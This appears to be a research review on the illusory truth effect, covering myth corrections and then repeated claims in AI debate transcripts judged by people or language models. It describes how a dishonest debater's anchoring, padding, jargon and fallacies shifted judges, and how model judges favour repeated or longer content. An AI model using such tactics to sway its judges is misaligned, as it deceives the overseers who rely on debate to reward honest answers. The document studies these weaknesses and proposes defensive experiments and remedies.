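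Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017), in *Reminders and repetition of misinformation*, tested the advice not to repeat a myth when correcting it. Corrections that explicitly repeated the false information reduced its influence more than corrections that avoided it. Readers can probably update a belief more easily when the old claim and the new information appear together, and a correction that never mentions the claim may leave them unsure what it is correcting.

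The fear of familiarity backfire is most plausible for people who have never heard the claim, since the correction is their only exposure to it. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) corrected novel false claims in three experiments with more than 1,700 participants and tested them a week later. Results varied somewhat between the experiments, but overall people who had read the corrections did not hold stronger misconceptions than a control group that had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against familiarity backfire, because the readers were new to the claims, the delay was long enough for details to fade, and the control group provided the missing baseline.

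Some apparent backfires probably come from noisy measurement. A person's rating of a myth may move up or down by a point from one week to the next for no particular reason. If a correction has only a weak effect on that person, the second rating will sometimes be higher than the first, and the correction will seem to have backfired. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *The backfire effect after correcting misinformation is strongly associated with reliability* by comparing people who received corrections with people who only rated the same claims twice. No claim backfired more often with a correction than without one, and apparent backfires were most common for the claims that people rated least consistently.

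A correction may still backfire when readers distrust it. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, gave people corrections of claims they had not seen before and found no backfire, either immediately or after a week. In a third experiment, corrections that participants had reason to distrust did increase reliance on the false claim when people answered in their own words, but not when they used rating scales. In the earlier model, R counts only verdicts that a reader both remembers and accepts, so a distrusted correction is like a forgotten one. It makes the claim familiar without giving the reader a reason to reject it.

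The model may also explain why backfire is so hard to produce. With figures from the Truth Effect Database, it predicts that corrected claims would seem truer than new ones only if a reader forgot or rejected more than three quarters of the corrections. Ordinary readers are unlikely to do that within a week of reading an explanation. Older readers who saw a label without an explanation several times might do so after longer delays, and the later experiments do not rule this out.

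Ye and colleagues likewise regard the worry about backfire as "less warranted than previously feared". There is much better evidence that the benefit of a correction fades, and corrections may need repeating for readers over 65. A fact-checker who stays silent to avoid spreading a myth gives up that benefit to prevent a harm that controlled experiments have rarely found.

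## Repeated claims in AI debate transcripts

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers over several turns, and a judge, either a person or a weaker language model, chooses between them. Developers could then reward the winning system in training, but this encourages honesty only if a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, so it matters what persuades the judge.

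*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) measured how often arguments recur in AI debates. Four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, held eight-turn debates on 71 motions from university debating championships, each in six languages. Another model split every turn into separate arguments, and Lai calculated how close in meaning each argument was to its nearest match earlier in the debate. Similarity rose over the turns, partly because later arguments have more earlier ones to resemble. The most similar pairs included rebuttals and refinements as well as restatements.

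A judge can read a claim again because the debater who made it repeats it, because the opponent quotes it to deny it, or because someone adds to it. If a debater makes a claim in the opening speech, the opponent quotes it in the rebuttal, and both repeat it in closing, the judge has read it four times within minutes.

### How a judge's position compares with the experiments

Most experiments on the illusory truth effect used lists of unconnected statements. The table compares their conditions with those of a debate judge. Its last column is inferred, because nobody has tested these predictions on debates.

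| Condition | The debate judge | Likely influence on the illusory truth effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Decides minutes after reading | Leaves it near its strongest |
| Number of repetitions | Meets the central claims several times | Strengthens it a little beyond one repetition |
| Warning | Knows before reading that one side defends a false answer | Weakens it, perhaps by half |
| Judging truth | Reads in order to reach a verdict, but rates no single claim | Weakens it somewhat |
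| Knowledge | Knows too little to check most claims | Leaves it in place |
| Rebuttal | Reads an opponent's objections to disputed claims | Weakens or reverses it if the judge accepts and remembers the objections |

The judge is warned that one of the two answers is wrong, and this warning resembles the early notice in Jalbert and colleagues' experiments. But the judge still does not know which supporting claims to doubt, because a dishonest debater can defend a false answer with mostly true statements.

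Judging a debate only partly resembles an accuracy focus, because a judge gives one verdict at the end and can read past a supporting claim without deciding whether it is true. The protection from an accuracy focus seems to last because people recall a contradicting fact, which judges without the relevant knowledge cannot do. However, a debate verdict comes quickly, and rating claims about invented brands removed the effect over a gap of about a minute.

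Rebuttal is the hardest condition to assess. Corrections after the exposure phase reversed the effect, but they came from researchers whom participants had no reason to distrust. A debate judge reads objections from an opponent whose job is to object, and true claims attract objections as well as false ones. In the earlier model of remembered verdicts, suppose a judge would call an undisputed repeated claim true 66% of the time. If the judge accepts and remembers 60% of the objections to false claims and 20% of those to true claims, belief falls to 26% for false claims and 53% for true ones. If the judge accepts and remembers 40% of the objections to each, belief falls to 40% for both, and the rebuttals don't help the judge tell true claims from false ones.

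Debates differ from the lists in three further ways. First, the judge chooses between answers, so making a claim seem truer matters only as far as the answer depends on it. Second, both sides repeat themselves, and if they do so equally often, the effects may roughly cancel. Third, the judge knows that the debaters want to persuade. Newspaper readers grew suspicious of an interviewee who kept returning to the same point about microcredit, and a judge may also lose trust in a debater who does this.

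### Debates with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people who know little about a subject. They recruited 507 people for five conditions and used ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Judges chose between two statements and said how confident they were. They then read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Among judges who answered the debated question both times, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not change significantly when a single adviser argued for one answer (51.3% to 48.8%).

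So debate can help people even though debaters repeat claims. But all the debates had the same number of turns, and no condition varied how often a claim appeared. The judges also chose an answer before the debate, which required them to consider whether the two disputed statements were accurate. Any illusory truth effect may therefore have been smaller for those statements than in a debate without this step.

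The closest existing test of repetition is an experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used language models to write six-turn debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. For each story, they then rewrote one side's speeches in ways that might exploit a weakness in human judgment and left the other side's unchanged. They applied each method to the honest side in some debates and to the dishonest side in others, to separate its effect from the strength of the case.

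One method, which they call anchoring, uses repetition. The debater opens with one interpretation of the evidence, then returns to it in the rebuttal and presents it as the standard for weighing everything else. The other methods were extra length, technical jargon and logical fallacies. The analysis included answers from 369 judges, who each read one debate.

| Method | Shift towards the side using it, in percentage points | 95% interval |
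|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result was statistically significant. The anchoring figure has a wide interval, but even a precise figure would not estimate the illusory truth effect, because the method changes the framing as well as the number of mentions, and Liu and colleagues' instructions discouraged bare repetition. The anchored side also referred to its best point an extra time in the rebuttal, which might sway a judge by reminding them of a good argument.

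Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away from it. A random sample of such rewrites would therefore probably shift people less. The main analysis also treats all the verdicts as independent, although several people judged each debate and there were only four stories, so it is less certain that the 8.6-point effect would hold for new stories.

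Older studies compared debates of different lengths only indirectly. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate, whereas *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that debate did help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 paper attributed the difference to several features of its debates. They lasted until the judge chose to stop, the judge could not read the story in question, and the judge could ask the debaters questions. Because these features all changed at once, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length, and repetition is only one of the things that come with length.

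### Debates with model judges

Researchers have varied the number of rounds more often when the judge is another language model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), additional rounds helped when a single adviser argued for an answer, but not in debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found that the number of turns made little difference. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compared two turns with four, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and found no effect on its measure of how well debate rewards truthful debaters. It recommends repeating the comparison on more complex questions.

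Two newer studies did find differences, but in opposite directions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models through debates of one, two or three turns. When researchers deliberately weakened the judge, its verdicts stayed most reliable with three turns and least reliable with one, and the trained models' accuracy followed the same order. The paper's explanation is that a judge who cannot solve a problem alone has more to gain from an extra rebuttal. In *MADRAG* (2026), an advocate and a sceptic argued about the quality of an essay before a model judge marked it. Adding a second round sharply lowered the agreement score used to evaluate the marks.

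Comparing debates with different numbers of rounds can't isolate the effect of repetition, because each round adds new objections and evidence as well as restated claims. If extra rounds make no difference, it may be that none of this matters, or that useful rebuttals and misleading repetition cancel out. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that an argument that appears early and returns often can become an anchor for the rest of the models' discussion. This suggestion comes from case studies of a system in which debate had made judgments less robust, and no controlled test has followed.

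Length is a separate problem. The 2024 study of persuasive debaters found that model judges favoured longer arguments, even ones of lower quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested model judges on answers lengthened with a repetitive list, and found that all of them could be misled, though GPT-4 resisted much better than the others. The test doesn't show whether a judge that prefers the padded answer is responding to its length or its repeated content.

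### Do language models rate repeated statements as truer?

For *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), an early test, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues adapted the standard illusory truth experiment for a language model. They also asked the model to rate how interesting, important and positive statements were. If repetition raised every rating, that would show a general preference for familiar things, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, since withdrawn, rated repeated statements as truer, but its other ratings did not change significantly.

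Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, repeated the test on four newer small models. Each model played a social media user and read five news feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other posts appeared once. With the feeds still in its context, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Across 100 statements and many random feeds, this produced 336,000 ratings. The table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

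| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings by about a sixth of the length of the scale, which is close to the rise after five showings in Hassan and Barber's first experiment with people. Llama's ratings rose slightly, and GPT-5-nano's did not rise. Bouleimen and colleagues attribute Gemma's rise to a real illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than any of its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. The two models differ less than this classification implies. Qwen's truth ratings also rose much more than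 its interest and sentiment ratings, so its classification depends on the importance ratings alone.

The surrounding posts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves, so a result from a news feed may not carry over to a debate. Bouleimen and colleagues also cite a finding by Geng and colleagues that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion. The absence of an effect in GPT-5-nano therefore doesn't show that related models' stated beliefs will stay the same when someone argues with them.

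*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tests models on conflicting documents, which is closer to what a judge has to do. Naphade collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and web documents on both sides of each. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. These were either different documents or rewordings of a single one. The rewordings changed the answer more often in all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, changed its answer 69.8% of the time with rewordings and 62.9% with different documents. Different documents changed answers more often when there were only one or two, but rewordings did so as the number grew.

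Naphade calls this an illusory truth effect, but the rewordings' clean prose may have persuaded the models more than the repetition did. A language model wrote the rewordings, while the different documents were extracts from web pages, most of which offered weak evidence.

When the models first read one document on each side, much as a debate judge does, they changed their answers less often, and Llama-3.1-70B now gave more weight to different documents than to rewordings. Rewordings still had the stronger effect on some smaller models in certain scenarios. This suggests that an opposing case weakens the effect of repetition but does not remove it, at least in weaker judges.

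In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) tested 13 open-weight models. They preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that increasing repetition eventually changed the model's answer to some questions, while no amount changed its answer to others. On this account, each repetition does not count as additional evidence, and a model's internal representation of the question limits how far repetition can shift its answer.

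### Similar results with different causes

A model may rate repeated statements as truer for different reasons than people do. In people, the effect shrinks over days as memory fades. A language model has the whole transcript available while it produces its verdict, so it doesn't forget in this way, though a claim's position in a long text can still matter. Naphade's models were less likely to change their initial answer when the evidence confirming it came first.

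Language models may have a counterpart to fluency, since a sentence that has already appeared in the text is easier for them to predict. But nobody has shown that models use this ease as a sign of truth, or that they have anything like the feeling that people mistake for truth. Alternatively, a model may have learned from its training text that widely repeated claims tend to be correct, and may treat one speaker's repetitions as independent reports. Naphade similarly suggests that models confuse repetition with consensus. This explanation resembles the rational account of the effect in people and has the same weak point.

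Repetition can also affect a model during training. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of biases in language models, cites evidence that models express high confidence in false claims that occurred often in their training data. A judge with this tendency would favour such a claim even if a debater stated it only once.

The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Asking people to recall what they know gives them a chance to find a contradicting fact, but asking the models in Naphade's study to reason step by step shifted their answers by less than one percentage point on average. The cause also matters for research, because a trial on model judges cannot replace one on people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped people but gave mixed results for models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically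 significant.

### An experiment on repetition alone

No published study appears to vary how often a claim occurs in a debate while keeping the rest of the transcript the same. The evidence on lists, anchoring and rounds is not enough to estimate how much repetition changes a judge's verdict, and using the average effect from trivia experiments would be guesswork.

A few changes to Liu and colleagues' design would fill this gap. Researchers would start with debates on many questions with known answers and pick one central claim from the honest side and one from the dishonest side. They would then prepare versions of every transcript in which each side states its claim either once or four times. Each judge would read one version and choose an answer.

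Several details would decide whether the results mean anything:

- Where a restatement is missing, a remark of the same length that adds no evidence should fill the space, because judges may favour longer speeches.
- The opponent's speeches should stay identical, including the number of times they quote the claim. A separate experiment could vary the quotations.
- The single statement should appear early in some transcripts and late in others, since otherwise its position could explain the result.
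- Judges should rate the truth of the central claims only after giving their verdict. Asking earlier would create an accuracy focus.

The main outcome is the difference in accuracy between debates where only the honest side repeats its claim and debates where only the dishonest side does. If repetition moves verdicts by s percentage points towards the side that repeats its claim, accuracy rises by s in the first case and falls by s in the second, so the difference is 2s. Averaging accuracy across the two cases would cancel the effect.

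If accuracy is near 50% and s is 8.6 points, the combined shift in Liu and colleagues' study, an experiment needs about 270 judges across the two cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs about 1,200 if s is 4 points and 4,900 if s is 2. The anchoring condition in that study had a planned total of 80 judges. Model judges can read thousands of transcripts cheaply, but the results would apply only to those models.

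Another group could read the claim four times in different words, or with a new piece of evidence each time. Comparing these with exact repetition would show whether judges respond to the wording, the claim or the evidence. The truth ratings would help explain a shift in verdicts. If judges favour the side that repeats its claim but do not rate the claim as truer, they may have found that side's case easier to follow.

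### Remedies for transcripts

One remedy is to merge restated claims before the judge reads them, so that each claim appears once with its evidence and objections. Naphade recommends removing duplicate evidence but did not test this. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that groups retrieved documents by claim before a model uses them to answer a question, so that extra copies need not have more influence on the answer. Nobody seems to have tried this on debates with human or model judges.

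Merging debate claims automatically would be difficult. Lai compared similarity scores with human judgments of 200 pairs of arguments and found only a weak rank correlation of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that judged the pairs directly did better, at 0.55. An argument can have nearly the same content as one it rebuts, so a program that merged the two might delete an objection the judge needs.

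Rating each claim when it first appears has worked for trivia, headlines and product claims, though less reliably for people without relevant knowledge. Researchers have not tested it on transcripts. Lai's debates contained almost four arguments per turn, or about 31 in eight turns. Rating that many is manageable for one debate but would take a lot of work for thousands. Early ratings might also favour the first speaker, because the judge would commit to a view before reading the reply. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Asking for ratings right after the first rebuttal might be safer, but this is also untested.

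Developers can also ask debaters to repeat themselves less. When Lai told the models to include at least one new argument, example or consequence in each turn, their arguments became slightly less similar to earlier ones in all six languages. A separate model judged the debates more engaging and their final arguments better, but these gains were significant only in English. The study did not measure whether judges found the right answer more often.

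*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses a prompt that instructs model judges not to credit the same argument more than once. The instruction is easy to add, but it is unclear whether it works. In people, a notice just before the judgment did little unless it explained the effect and researchers reinforced it. Schuster developed a method that reduced models' repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of their original preferences among sources. That is the strongest tested result for models, but it concerns conflicting sources, not debates.

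Human judges might benefit from help in noticing manipulation. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This is a correlation, and people who already doubted a side may have been more likely to call it biased. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but this is also a correlation. It is not known whether directing judges to the evidence behind each claim would reduce the effect of repetition.

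Using several judges is a less promising remedy, although confidence-weighted voting raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' study from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Voting removes only mistakes that differ between judges, and repetition would probably push most judges the same way. If repetition by the dishonest side lowered each judge's chance of being right from 55% to 45%, a majority of three independent judges would be right 42.5% of the time instead of 57.5%, a larger drop than for a single judge.
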